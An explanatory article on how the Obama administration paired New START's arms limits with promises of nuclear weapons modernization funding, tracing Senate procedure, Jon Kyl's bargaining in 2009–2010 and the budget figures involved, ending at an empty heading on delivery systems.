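# Nuclear modernization funding and the Senate's approval of New START

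## What was New START, and why did it need Republican votes?

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited the long-range nuclear weapons each country could keep ready for use. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague on April 8, 2010. The US Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26, and it was in force from February 2011 until it expired in February 2026. Before the Senate vote, the Obama administration promised large sums for American nuclear weapons and assured senators in writing that the treaty would not restrict missile defense. The administration paired arms limits with more spending on nuclear weapons partly because of what the treaty did and partly because of how the Senate votes on treaties.

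### The limits

New START covered three kinds of delivery systems: land-based missiles of intercontinental range, missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. Article II of the treaty, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic arms, set three ceilings and gave each country seven years to get under them:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
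- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not

A launcher is the silo, truck, or submarine tube from which a missile is fired. It counts as deployed when it contains a missile. The limit of 800 also counts empty launchers, so it restricts how many spare silos and tubes each side can have.

In 2014 the Pentagon settled on a force of 400 missiles in silos, 240 on submarines and 60 bombers, for a total of 700. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the other hundred that brought the count to 800 were 50 empty silos, 4 test launchers, 40 tubes on the two submarines in overhaul at any given time, and 6 bombers out of service.

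Each country could choose its own mix of weapons within the ceilings. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or the shorter-range "tactical" weapons, of which Russia had far more. Article V expressly allowed both countries to modernize and replace their weapons, so an American promise to build new missiles or bombers would not in itself breach the treaty.

Inspections were the more pressing matter in 2010. The 1991 START treaty (START I) had let each side inspect the other's bases, but it expired on December 5, 2009, before negotiators had finished its successor. A much looser 2002 agreement, the Moscow Treaty, was still in force, but it had relied on START I for verification. Neither country therefore had the right to inspect the other's missile bases. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, testified that without a new treaty Russia would face no constraints and "we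 have no insight into what they're doing" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation*, 2010).

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Up to ten of these were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile carried, picked a missile at random, and checked it against the list. They never counted the whole arsenal. The random choice was meant to keep a country that cheated from knowing which missile would be checked.

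### The bomber rule

New START's warhead ceiling was about 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's upper limit of 2,200 and 74 percent below START I's limit of 6,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. These percentages don't measure the real reduction in warheads, because the treaties counted them differently. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many it carried, and counted bombers as carrying far fewer than they could. The Moscow Treaty had no counting rules. New START counted the actual warheads on each deployed missile but counted each deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead, though some could carry as many as 20.

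There were several reasons for this odd number. Neither country routinely keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers; both store them in bunkers at or near the air base. Edward Warner, the defense secretary's representative at the talks, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that counting actual loads would have given each bomber a zero. Both governments also had an older reason to count bombers leniently. Bombers are slow and a president can recall them, so they are less useful than missiles for a surprise attack. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, reported another explanation from US officials, that the Americans had wanted to count real bomber weapons but the Russians refused because they did not want inspectors in their storage bunkers.

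In March 2010, Kristensen estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads, of which the new rule would count about 1,650. Russia had about 2,600, of which it would count about 1,740. Roughly 1,300 warheads would drop out of the count without being moved, and the United States would be only about 100 above the new ceiling before making any cuts. The treaty did not require either side to destroy any warheads.

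Conservative opponents of the treaty also disliked the rule. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* called it much more permissive than the Moscow Treaty, which it said counted all nuclear warheads at bomber bases. But the United States chose that counting method itself. The Moscow Treaty didn't require it, and Russia counted no bomber weapons at all.

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, thought the critics were being a little unfair. In Arms Control Wonk's *Prague Treaty Cuts Are Modest, Real* (2010), he granted that comparing the three warhead limits meant comparing "apples, oranges and maybe a ham sandwich", but he argued that the limit of 700 missiles and bombers in service was the important one. He estimated that the United States had about 798 in service, excluding long-empty silos and aircraft that had moved to conventional work, and would have to retire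 or convert about 100.

Russia didn't have to make any cuts to meet even the limit of 700 missiles and bombers. The first exchange of data, in early 2011, showed that it had 1,537 warheads on 521 missiles and bombers. Kristensen noted in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that this put Russia under the warhead limit seven years early. The warhead limit may have mattered more later. Russia's count rose to 1,796 in September 2016, as new missiles with several warheads each came into service, then fell to 1,444 by the deadline in February 2018. Russia was retiring old missiles in those years anyway, so it is hard to know how much of that drop was due to the treaty.

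Lewis seems right that the cuts to American delivery systems were modest but real, and Kristensen also seems right that the warhead cut came largely from the way warheads were counted. Kristensen still supported the treaty because he saw it as a way to restore verification, and he hoped that such a modest text would be easier to ratify.

### Advice and consent

Under Article II of the US Constitution, a president can make a treaty only with the "advice and consent" of the Senate, which requires the agreement of two-thirds of the senators present. The president, not the Senate, ratifies the treaty, and may decline to do so even after the Senate consents. In the U.S. Senate's interview *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*, Rynearson, who used to draft treaty-related texts for senators, explains that because the Senate can refuse its consent for any reason, it can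 also set terms for giving it.

The Senate gives its consent to a treaty in a document called the resolution of ratification. The Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings and sends a draft to the full Senate, where members can propose changes. These changes need only a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), but the final vote on the resolution requires a two-thirds majority.

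The Senate can also amend the treaty itself, but the president then has to reopen negotiations and get the other country to agree. Terms in the resolution leave the text unchanged, and the president can ratify subject to them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022). Supporters of New START argued that any amendment to the text would kill the treaty, and the Senate voted such amendments down. Senators who wanted concessions but also wanted the treaty to survive had to get them into the resolution or directly from the administration.

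The Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) prints the full text of the final resolution, which contains 14 conditions, 3 understandings and 12 declarations.

Conditions bind the president. One required a report every January on whether Russia was complying. Understandings set out how the United States interprets the treaty, and are included in the instrument of ratification, the formal paper that the two governments exchange, so that Russia receives them. Under one, a long-range missile launched from a railway car would count toward the limits like any other. Declarations express the Senate's intent and oblige nobody to act. In one, the senators said that the United States should keep helping Russia secure and dismantle old weapons.

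Whether a provision is labeled a declaration or a condition can matter as much as its wording. In the draft that the committee approved in September 2010, a declaration called on the president to pursue an agreement with Russia on tactical nuclear weapons. By December this had become a condition. Before the treaty could take effect, the president had to certify that the United States would seek to open such talks within a year, though neither version could oblige Russia to take part.

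### Sixty-seven votes

The treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 voted, so 34 senators could block it. In the last weeks of 2010, the Democrats and the two independents who sat with them held 58 seats. Even if all 58 voted for the treaty, they needed nine Republicans. Physics Today's *White House fights for New START treaty* also gives this figure. Three senators were absent on the day of the vote, which lowered the requirement to 65.

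The treaty would need 14 Republican votes instead of nine if the Senate waited until January 2011 to vote. Republicans had gained six Senate seats in the November 2010 elections, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Policy and 2010 Midterms*. One of the six winners, Mark Kirk of Illinois, took his seat that month because he had also won a special election for the remainder of the old term. The other five would arrive in January, leaving the Senate with 51 Democrats and 2 independents, according to ProPublica's *Current Members of the Senate in the 112th Congress*.

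So the administration wanted a vote in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress, when members who have just lost their seats can still vote and most of the newly elected cannot (The Moscow Times, 2010). Senate procedure was a second reason to hurry. The Foreign Relations Committee had already approved the resolution by 14 votes to 4, but a treaty still pending when a new Congress begins goes back to the committee, which has to report it again. A delay of a few weeks would also have meant that the president needed five more Republican votes, which gave Republicans who were still undecided in November considerable bargaining power.

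### Money outside the treaty

The administration could not offer Republicans better terms with Russia without going back to Moscow, but it could offer assurances about what the treaty meant, and it could offer side payments. A side payment is something of value that one party gives, outside an agreement's terms, to win support for the agreement. In November 2010, for example, the administration tried to ease Republican concerns by announcing that it would request another $4.1 billion over five years for the nuclear weapons complex, as Congressional Digest reported. This money was not in any article of New START, and Russia had no part in it.

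Spending on American nuclear weapons comes out of two budgets. The Department of Energy, through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), pays for the warheads and for the weapons complex (the laboratories and factories that design, build and maintain them, such as Los Alamos in New Mexico and the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee). The Department of Defense pays for missiles and other delivery systems. Congress funds the two through different spending bills, and the bill that funds the NNSA also pays for dams and waterways. A figure for "nuclear modernization" may refer to one of these budgets or to both, and the totals differ enormously.

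The president controls neither budget. Each year the White House sends Congress a request, but only Congress can appropriate money, meaning pass the law that makes it available. Congress can approve more than the president requested, less, or nothing. The House of Representatives has no vote on treaties but has a full say over spending, and Republicans had just won control of it. Obama could therefore promise senators only that he would ask for the money. The proposed spending plan ran for ten years and he could serve at most six more, so some of the requests would be left to his successor.

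One condition in the resolution of ratification requires the president to certify that he intends to "request full funding" for two costly new buildings for the weapons complex once their design is complete. Both chambers of Congress would decide in later votes whether to provide the funding.

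## What did Republican senators ask for, and what were they offered?

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, used to joke that there had been two negotiations, one with the Russians and one with the Senate. She recalled in Carnegie Council's *Negotiating the New START Treaty* (2021) that when people asked which was harder, she called it "a toss-up". The negotiation with the Senate began in the summer of 2009, before there was a treaty to vote on, and continued until two days before the final vote.

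Jon Kyl of Arizona did most of the Republicans' bargaining over money, while John McCain, the state's other senator, dealt with the White House on missile defense. Kyl was the minority whip, the party's second-ranking senator, and had led the successful campaign against the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. Several Republican colleagues had said they would follow his lead on New START, according to The Moscow Times' *Key U.S. Lawmaker Noncommittal New START* (2010). The White House counted at least 30 meetings and conversations with Kyl or his staff about the treaty between August 2009 and mid-November 2010, according to *Obama Pushes for Vote on New START* (Collina, 2010).

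### The plan that Congress required

In July 2009 Kyl proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would have barred any cuts under the coming treaty until the administration met a list of conditions. The Senate passed a much weaker version, which became section 1251 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2010. It required the president to submit, along with the treaty, a ten-year plan for keeping the warheads safe and reliable, modernizing the weapons complex, and maintaining the delivery systems. Section 1251 did not require Congress to fund the plan, or the Senate to wait for the funding before voting on the treaty.

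On July 23 Kyl and five other senators had asked Obama for such a plan in a short letter. The others were Republicans McCain and Richard Lugar and Democrats Carl Levin, John Kerry and Robert Byrd. Kyl then wrote in an article that the letter made clear that modernization "must accompany START ratification". Jeffrey Lewis printed the whole letter in Arms Control Wonk's *The Kyl Amendment* (2009) and objected that this was "not even remotely what the letter said". Lewis was right about the text, since the six had asked only for a plan and a cost estimate. But by the end of the year every Republican in the Senate had endorsed a position close to Kyl's.

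### The letter of December 2009

On December 15, 2009, all 40 Republican senators and Joseph Lieberman, an independent who sat with the Democrats, wrote to Obama. They said they did not believe further cuts could be in the national interest "in the absence of a significant program to modernize our nuclear deterrent" (CBS News, *Senators Call for Nuclear Upgrades as Part of Treaty*). The 41 signers were seven more than the number needed to block a treaty.

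Kingston Reif, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, went through the letter's requests in an interview with Daily Kos. The senators wanted:

- full and timely "life extension" of two existing weapons, the B61 bomb and the W76 submarine warhead, which means replacing aging parts so that they can stay in service
- money for a "modern warhead"
- full funding for stockpile surveillance (the regular inspection of warheads for signs of aging) and for science and engineering work at the laboratories
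- a replacement for the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, the planned building known as the CMRR
- a replacement for the uranium facilities at Y-12 in Oak Ridge, known as the UPF

The "modern warhead" was the contentious item. Congress had stopped funding a new design, the Bush administration's Reliable Replacement Warhead, and had just repealed the program's authorization in the act that contained section 1251. According to Harvey, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the 41 senators asked for new approaches to life extension "involving replacement, or possibly, component reuse". That wording left open how new the warhead would have to be.

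The signers also told Obama, wrongly, that the act already required a plan to modernize the "nuclear deterrent". Congress had applied the word "modernize" to the weapons complex, and had asked only for safer and more reliable warheads and for maintenance of the delivery systems. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *What the strategic posture commission really says about nuclear reductions and modernization* (2010) accused the senators of grossly distorting the law. The complaint was fair but had little bearing on the bargaining, because senators could ask for more than the law required in return for their votes on the treaty. Harvey thought that Obama had little choice but to accommodate some of the signers.

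### The first offers

In February 2010 the administration asked Congress for $7.0 billion for the NNSA's weapons work in fiscal 2011, which began that October. This was $624 million, or nearly 10 percent, more than the year before. Linton Brooks, who had run the NNSA under George W. Bush, said of the request, "I'd have killed for that budget" (Reif 2010, *New START and Nuclear Modernization*).

Daily Kos concluded that the request fully funded everything in the December letter except the vague "modern warhead". That may have been true for one year, but most of the money for the two new buildings would have to come from later budgets, because they were still in design and the NNSA did not expect to finish them until 2022.

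Kyl's test for the modernization program became stricter during the spring. Early in the year he said that the Senate would find it very hard to support the treaty without a program that "satisfies the requirements of the secretary of defense". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that Kyl would get such a program, because the defense secretary, Robert Gates, had a leading role in writing the administration's policy. In April, Gates endorsed the plan as "credible" in his preface to the Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's statement of nuclear policy.

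By then Kyl was asking for more than the secretary's approval. The Washington Times (2010) reported that in March he and Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, had written to Obama that Obama's success in getting the plan "fully funded in the authorization and appropriations process" could have a significant effect on the Senate. Lieberman also said his vote would depend largely on the modernization plan. In April Kyl told the Wall Street Journal that the funding looked inadequate and that he disliked the administration's restrictions on replacement parts for warheads. He said he would not help ratify a treaty unless he was sure of a "commitment on the other side to an adequate plan".

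The administration submitted that plan in May, together with the treaty. It proposed to spend $80 billion on the NNSA's weapons work over ten years, which was $10 billion more than the existing baseline. It also proposed to spend about $100 billion on delivery systems.

Kyl was not satisfied with either figure. He and Bob Corker, a Republican from Tennessee, later explained why in a memo to their Republican colleagues, *Progress in Defining Nuclear Modernization Requirements* (Kyl and Corker, 2010). They wrote that about $70 billion of the $80 billion would go to "keeping the lights on", which meant safety, security, upkeep of old buildings and routine maintenance of warheads. About half of the remaining $10 billion would come from the Department of Defense. The rest was savings the administration expected from low inflation, which the two senators doubted would appear.

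They also complained that much of the increase would not come until 2016 or later, when Obama might no longer be in office. The weapons laboratories shared this worry. Michael Anastasio, the director of Los Alamos, had told the Senate Armed Services Committee in July that he was concerned about how much of the planned increase fell in the second half of the decade.

General Chilton told senators that the $100 billion for delivery systems would pay for the upkeep of existing missiles and bombers and for a new class of submarine. It did not include a new bomber, a new land-based missile or a new air-launched cruise missile, because the Pentagon was still studying them. Chilton thought there was time to decide on those later, and he recommended that the Senate approve the treaty.

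### Kyl's terms in August

On August 3, 2010, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee put off its vote on the treaty until mid-September. Kerry, the committee's chairman, later said he had the votes to approve it but had agreed to a Republican request for more time.

Kyl set out his terms the next day. He said the commitment he wanted could cost up to $10 billion more than the administration had pledged, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START*. He also wanted Congress to appropriate the extra funds and wanted to see the administration's budget plans. Arms Control Association's *Sen. Kyl Attempts to Kill New START with More Quibbles* reports that he asked for assurances that both the fiscal 2011 spending bills and the president's fiscal 2012 budget would reflect the modernization plan.

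Kyl denied that he was setting a price for his support. He said he wanted "a more precise and higher degree of commitment", so that the program would not "go for a while and peter out". But he mentioned $10 billion while he was deciding whether to back the treaty, which came very close to naming a price. The other two terms do fit his description. A president can easily announce a ten-year plan, but money that Congress has already appropriated is much harder to take back.

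These terms created a scheduling problem because the White House normally releases its budget in February. The fiscal 2012 figures would not appear until February 2011, after the new Congress had arrived. Kyl acknowledged that it would be hard to finish before the November elections and said the Senate might need a lame-duck session if it wanted to vote in 2010.

### Partial answers in September

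The administration and Senate Democrats tried to meet both demands for proof. On September 15, Vice President Joe Biden wrote to Kerry that the administration would update the ten-year plan and provide a revised 2012 figure that fall. The committee approved the treaty the next day.

In late September, Congress passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds the government when the regular spending bills are late, generally at the previous year's level. The administration pressed for an exception for the NNSA, and Congress agreed to let the agency spend at the new, higher rate. In a November 29 Senate debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010), Kerry said this gave the agency an additional $100 million over two months. Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee that writes the NNSA's spending bill, said in the same debate that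 he had frozen or cut almost everything else in that bill.

Kyl had some appropriated money by October, as he had asked, but it covered only two months. He and Corker pointed out in their memo that Congress would have to renew the increase in December.

### The offer in Arizona

On November 12, ten days after the midterm elections, three officials flew to Arizona to see Kyl. They were James Miller from the Pentagon, General Chilton, and Neile Miller, the deputy head of the NNSA. In a meeting that lasted three hours they told him that the administration would:

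- request $7.6 billion for the NNSA's weapons work in fiscal 2012, $600 million more than in 2011
- add $4.1 billion over five years
- raise the ten-year total from $80 billion to about $85 billion

Kyl saw the 2012 budget figures about three months before their normal release, and White House officials said it was highly unusual to have final numbers so early. Kyl and Corker calculated that the plan had grown by $5.4 billion to $6.2 billion over ten years, a little more than half the highest figure Kyl had mentioned in August.

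Richard Verma (2015), who handled relations with Congress for the State Department, forwarded a summary of the meeting to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton in emails that the department has since released. According to the emails, Kyl found the briefing very helpful and thought his questions were being answered. His remaining requests were mostly small or about wording. He asked about a $30 million shortfall for neutron generators (a warhead component) at Sandia National Laboratories, and about tritium production. He suggested a graph to explain the spending on the two new buildings, and had apparently drawn one by hand. He also wanted the updated plan to say explicitly that the administration was committed to a new nuclear cruise missile.

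Kyl's larger worries were future funding and time. He was concerned that "budget hawks and doves" in future Congresses would oppose the spending, the hawks because of the deficit and the doves because it was for nuclear weapons. He wanted the administration to brief the appropriators early and to help with the Democrats. According to the summary, he also said "several times" that it would be a challenge to absorb so much information and educate his colleagues before a vote in the lame-duck session.

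The officials came away hopeful. Verma told Clinton that James Miller had sensed Kyl was looking for a way to help them in the lame-duck session, "though he didn't say so explicitly". Clinton called this "somewhat encouraging" and asked whether Kyl would meet her and Biden on Wednesday, November 17.

### Kyl's refusal

On Monday, November 15, Kyl called the offer "a step in the right direction" but said he did not know whether it was enough. On Tuesday he said he did not think the Senate could complete the treaty that year, given the "complex and unresolved issues related to START and modernization."

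Baker (2010) reported in *G.O.P. Opposition Dims Hope for Arms Treaty With Russia* that the announcement "blindsided and angered" the White House, whose strategy had depended entirely on winning Kyl over. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*, a senior official later called it one of the administration's lowest moments.

The participants gave different accounts of what had gone wrong. Gary Samore, the White House coordinator for arms control, said that after the Arizona meeting the two sides had "reached basic agreement" on the level of funding. Kerry said there was no longer any substantive disagreement about the treaty and that Kyl, after months of talks, had no right to say there wasn't time. Another official said Kyl himself had proposed the lame-duck session, but admitted that the White House had only "some expectation, although not a guarantee" of a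 vote then. Lugar, the one Republican who openly supported a vote that year, suggested to a reporter that senators who would rather not vote look for reasons not to. A Senate staffer said the Republicans had won the elections and "the price for New START just went up".

Kyl said he appreciated the administration's efforts and wanted to keep talking, but that modernization was still unsettled and there was too little time.

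The emails support parts of both accounts. Most of the items left on Kyl's list were minor, which fits Samore's claim about money, and Kyl himself told the New York Times later that month that the offer was probably "all we're going to get out of them" in dollars. But officials had little reason to be surprised by his concern about the calendar, because he had raised it repeatedly on November 12 and they had written it down. The record doesn't show whether the lack of time was his real reason or a convenient one. Even before the elections, administration officials had been unsure whether they could ever win his support or whether he was stalling.

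Later accounts also disagree about whether there was a deal. Obama writes in his memoir *A Promised Land* that he had no choice but to make "a devil's bargain" with Republican leaders on money for the weapons complex, according to Perkovich's (2020) review, *Obama's Non-Nuclear Memoir*. A New York Times article by William Broad and David Sanger, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *President Obama's Twisted Nuclear Weapons Legacy*, says Obama struck a deal "with Republicans" but Kyl refused to conclude one. The Foreign Service Journal's (2021) review of Gottemoeller's memoir says Kyl bargained for more than a trillion dollars of modernization "and still voted no".

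Broad and Sanger's version fits the events of 2010 best. Obama promised the money, but neither of the two top Republican leaders promised anything in return, and Kyl said on television on December 19 that he would "absolutely" oppose the treaty. The trillion dollars is much larger than any figure the two sides discussed that year. The administration's written plan came to about $85 billion for the NNSA and $100 billion for delivery systems over a decade.

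### What Kyl and Corker still wanted

The administration kept its offer in place after Kyl refused to back a vote, and sent the updated plan to the Senate on November 17, the day after his announcement. Officially, the increase was unrelated to the treaty. The administration said that it now understood the stockpile's needs better and that the designs of the two buildings had advanced. But it also still needed Republican votes, and the plan might win over senators other than Kyl.

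Supporters of the treaty also began to warn that the money depended on the vote. Gates said on November 20 that a failure to ratify would put modernization "at high risk". Three days earlier, Lugar had said that the Senate was unlikely to get either the treaty or modernization "unless we get real". Kyl had already partly accepted this argument in Arizona, where he told the officials that the funding would probably be easier to get with the treaty than without it. The threat was plausible because Democrats controlled the Senate and many of them had little enthusiasm for nuclear weapons spending.

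In their November 24 memo to Republican senators, Kyl and Corker wrote that the updated plan answered many, but not all, of their questions. They pointed out that $1.1 billion of the new $4.1 billion would go to pensions for contractors' employees, which was necessary but did not pay for modernization. Only $340 million would go to the CMRR and the UPF. The rest was for other construction and maintenance, and for warhead work.

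When the estimated cost of the two buildings rose steeply, the administration put off their full operation by one or two years, to 2023 for the CMRR and 2024 for the UPF. Kyl and Corker wanted more money sooner, to keep the buildings on schedule. They also wanted the administration to request the money in advance, for example for three years at a time, so that the projects would not depend on a new vote every year. They said that some of the NNSA's own budget specialists had recommended this, and cited a meeting between their staff and the agency on September 27.

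Republican senators asked what a new bomber and a new cruise missile would cost after 2015, and whether both would carry nuclear weapons. They were also pressing the Pentagon for a letter confirming that it would build nuclear-capable successors to the existing delivery systems. Because the administration wanted any new land-based missile to support "continued reductions" in nuclear weapons, they suspected it might not build one. They opposed any further cut in the stockpile, including warheads in storage, unless the administration had first found it to be in the national interest and obtained matching cuts from countries such as Russia.

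Finally, the senators demanded assurances from the members of Congress who would write the defense and spending bills. The administration couldn't meet this demand, because Obama controlled only the budget request.

Democrats thought the demands had gone on long enough. In the Senate on November 29, Dorgan went through the increases one by one, asked "How much is enough?" and said it was time "to take yes for an answer". He noted that the senators who wanted more money for nuclear weapons were also calling for large cuts in federal spending.

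The directors of the three weapons laboratories, whose worries Kyl and Corker had cited against the May plan, also supported the update. They wrote to Kerry and Lugar that they were "very pleased" with it and that the proposed budgets were adequate to maintain the arsenal under the treaty's limits. Their letter made it harder to argue that the plan was too small, but it didn't settle whether Congress would fund it.

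### The appropriators' letter and Obama's reply

On December 16, four senior members of the Senate Appropriations Committee sent Obama a joint letter supporting both ratification and full funding of the updated plan. They called this "a long-term commitment by each of us". The signers were Democrats Daniel Inouye, the committee's chairman, and Dianne Feinstein, and Republicans Thad Cochran and Lamar Alexander. Alexander, who like Corker represented Tennessee, where Y-12 is, had the letter printed in the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010).

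In return they asked Obama to include the money for the plan in his future budgets and to send Congress an updated plan with his budget every year. They also asked him to count the NNSA's modernization money as defense spending if he ever decided to limit non-defense spending, so that the limit would not apply to it.

The senators made the third request because the NNSA's budget is part of the Department of Energy's. A president who froze non-defense spending to reduce the deficit might freeze the warhead budget too. This was one way the program could "peter out", as Kyl had feared in August, without anyone openly deciding to end it.

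Obama replied to Alexander on December 20. He repeated that funding would increase by nearly 10 percent for 2011 and total more than $85 billion over ten years, and wrote that his administration would pursue the programs "for as long as I am President". He agreed to update the plan every year. If he limited non-defense spending, he would consider the NNSA's weapons funding "on the same basis as defense spending".

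This was close to what the four senators had asked for, but Obama committed himself only for his time in office, which would end before the plan did. And treating the NNSA like the Pentagon would not protect its funding if a later agreement cut defense spending too.

The senators' offer was also limited, because four appropriators could not bind the rest of their committee, let alone the House. But their letter came closest to the assurance that Kyl and Corker had demanded, and unlike Kyl, the four offered in it to vote for the treaty. Alexander told the Senate on December 21 that he would vote to ratify. He said that if the country was going to have fewer warheads, it should not be left with "a collection of wet matches".

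## How large was the price, and would the money have come anyway?

On December 21, the day Alexander announced that he would vote for the treaty, he put the administration's ten-year spending table into the Congressional Record. It covers only the NNSA's weapons work. The yearly totals for fiscal 2011 to 2020 add up to between $85.4 billion and $86.2 billion, which most senators rounded to $85 billion. The totals from 2017 on are ranges because the NNSA did not yet know what the CMRR and the UPF would cost.

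The administration had published the totals of its first plan in a White House fact sheet in May. Here are the two plans side by side, in billions of dollars and including expected inflation:

| Fiscal year | May plan | November plan | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 2013 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| 2015 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| 2016 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 0.5 |
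| 2017 | 8.9 | 8.9–9.0 | 0–0.1 |
| 2018 | 9.0 | 9.2–9.3 | 0.2–0.3 |
| 2019 | 8.7 | 9.4–9.6 | 0.7–0.9 |
| 2020 | 8.8 | 9.4–9.8 | 0.6–1.0 |
| Total | 80.0 | 85.4–86.2 | 5.4–6.2 |

Most of the new money came early. In the May plan, spending hardly grew until 2014 and then jumped in 2016, and Kyl, Corker and the laboratory directors had complained about this. The November plan raised spending in the years before the jump and left 2017 almost unchanged. That looks like a response to the complaint, although part of the pattern arose because the administration projected its extra pension costs only through 2016.

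The two new buildings, the CMRR and the UPF, would receive about $7 billion to $8 billion over the ten years, less than a tenth of the plan's total. Warhead work and running the existing plants would each cost far more. But the table leaves out part of the buildings' cost. In the plan, *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010), the administration estimated that the pair would cost between $7.9 billion and $12.3 billion. At the high end, roughly $4 billion of that would fall outside the table, mostly after 2020.

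### Four baselines

How much of the $85 billion was new money depends on what the NNSA would otherwise have received. Four comparisons give very different answers:

- $4.1 billion, the amount that the November plan added for fiscal 2012 to 2016
- $5.4 billion to $6.2 billion, the rise over the May plan across all ten years, which officials usually gave as about $5 billion
- about $15 billion, the rise over an earlier ten-year figure of $70 billion
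- $21.4 billion to $22.2 billion, the rise over fiscal 2010 spending if Congress had held it at $6.4 billion a year

In the Senate debate of December 22, printed in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4892, as Modified* (2010), Kyl said he was "a little distressed" by news stories saying that the administration had added another $4 billion in funding and that this should satisfy people like him. He also repeated his complaint about the pensions, which took up a quarter of the $4.1 billion.

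He was right about the pensions. Contractors run the laboratories and factories, and the government is liable for their pension plans. In the November update, the administration blamed the rising pension cost on falling markets, lower interest rates, investment decisions and new legal requirements. None of these involved Russia, and the government would have owed the money even if the Senate had rejected the treaty. Without the pensions, the November increase was about $3 billion over five years. Still, the pension money helped modernization indirectly. Kyl guessed that officials would otherwise have taken it from the accounts for warhead work, and he said he was glad to have it in the plan.

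The $15 billion comes from Kerry, who told the Senate in the same debate that Obama had raised the ten-year budget "from $70 billion to over $85 billion". Kerry didn't explain the $70 billion, but it is a reasonable baseline. Kyl and Corker had used the same figure for the cost of just keeping the complex going. It is also what the NNSA would have received if Congress had held its budget at the 2011 request of $7.0 billion for ten years, or if the 2010 budget had grown by about 1.6 percent a year, close to the rate of inflation.

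Kyl's December 22 estimate of the increase was almost the same as Kerry's, but the two men disagreed about whether it would be enough. Kyl counted $10 billion of new money in the May plan and another $4 billion to $6 billion in November. He guessed that the real figure would end up at roughly $20 billion over 10 to 12 years, as the designs of the two buildings advanced and their costs rose.

The largest figure, $21 billion to $22 billion, treats every dollar above the 2010 level as a concession. This overstates what the administration conceded, since a budget frozen for ten years would lose nearly a fifth of its purchasing power at 2 percent inflation. The 2010 level was also unusually low. By the administration's account, the NNSA's weapons budget had lost about 20 percent of its purchasing power since 2005. At the same inflation rate, the budget planned for 2020 would buy about 20 to 26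 percent more than the 2010 budget, which would roughly restore the agency's 2005 purchasing power.

### The condition of the weapons complex

Nobody in the debate denied that parts of the complex were in poor shape. Some of the buildings dated from 1942 and the Manhattan Project. Kyl told the Senate that when he visited Y-12, a man in charge of part of the plant said his biggest worry was keeping it going for another 10 or 12 years. Bad weather was interfering with work inside a building at Los Alamos, so the lab had to put a new roof on it, even though it expected to abandon the building in about that time. Kyl also cited more than $2 billion in documented maintenance problems that even the November plan would not fix within a decade.

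In their memo, Kyl and Corker asked their colleagues to picture a mechanic looking after eight racing Ferraris in a leaking garage from 1942. The cars have been in storage for about 30 years, and nobody has started an engine since 1992, the year of the last American nuclear test. All eight must still be ready to start at any moment.

According to the memo, the country had been able to make only a few plutonium "pits", the cores of nuclear weapons, since the Rocky Flats plant closed in 1989. The average warhead was nearly 30 years old. The military was supposed to return about 11 warheads of each type every year for the laboratories to take apart and inspect, but the NNSA had not met its inspection requirements for many years. Most of the designers with nuclear test experience were past retirement age. The administration confirmed part of this in its update, reporting that funding for the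 inspections had fallen by 27 percent after inflation between 2005 and 2009. It had since raised that funding by half, to $239 million a year.

The Strategic Posture Commission had reached a similar view before New START existed. Congress had set up this bipartisan panel under two former defense secretaries, William Perry and James Schlesinger. John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, quoted its findings to the Senate that some facilities were "genuinely decrepit" and that the complex's "intellectual infrastructure" was in serious trouble.

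But the age of the buildings did not mean the weapons were failing. Kyl and Corker wrote in their memo that the warheads had remained safe and reliable. The Arms Control Association's *New START and Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Management* argued that the existing life extension programs could keep the arsenal effective indefinitely. The administration reported that its scientists had been more successful than they expected at vouching for the warheads without nuclear tests. Reif asked whether anyone who thought the United States was falling behind would swap its arsenal for Russia's or China's.

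Kyl and Alexander also argued that new buildings would save money. Officials at Y-12 had told them that keeping the old facilities going cost about $200 million a year more than necessary. Alexander thought the investment would pay for itself after "maybe 15 years", though he admitted he wasn't sure of the number. At $200 million a year, recovering the cost of the UPF alone, estimated at $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion, would take 21 to 32 years. The poor condition of the old buildings was a better argument for replacing them. It is hard to believe that any administration would have kept uranium work in a 1940s factory forever, though it might well have put off the decision for several more years.

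### The $100 billion for delivery systems

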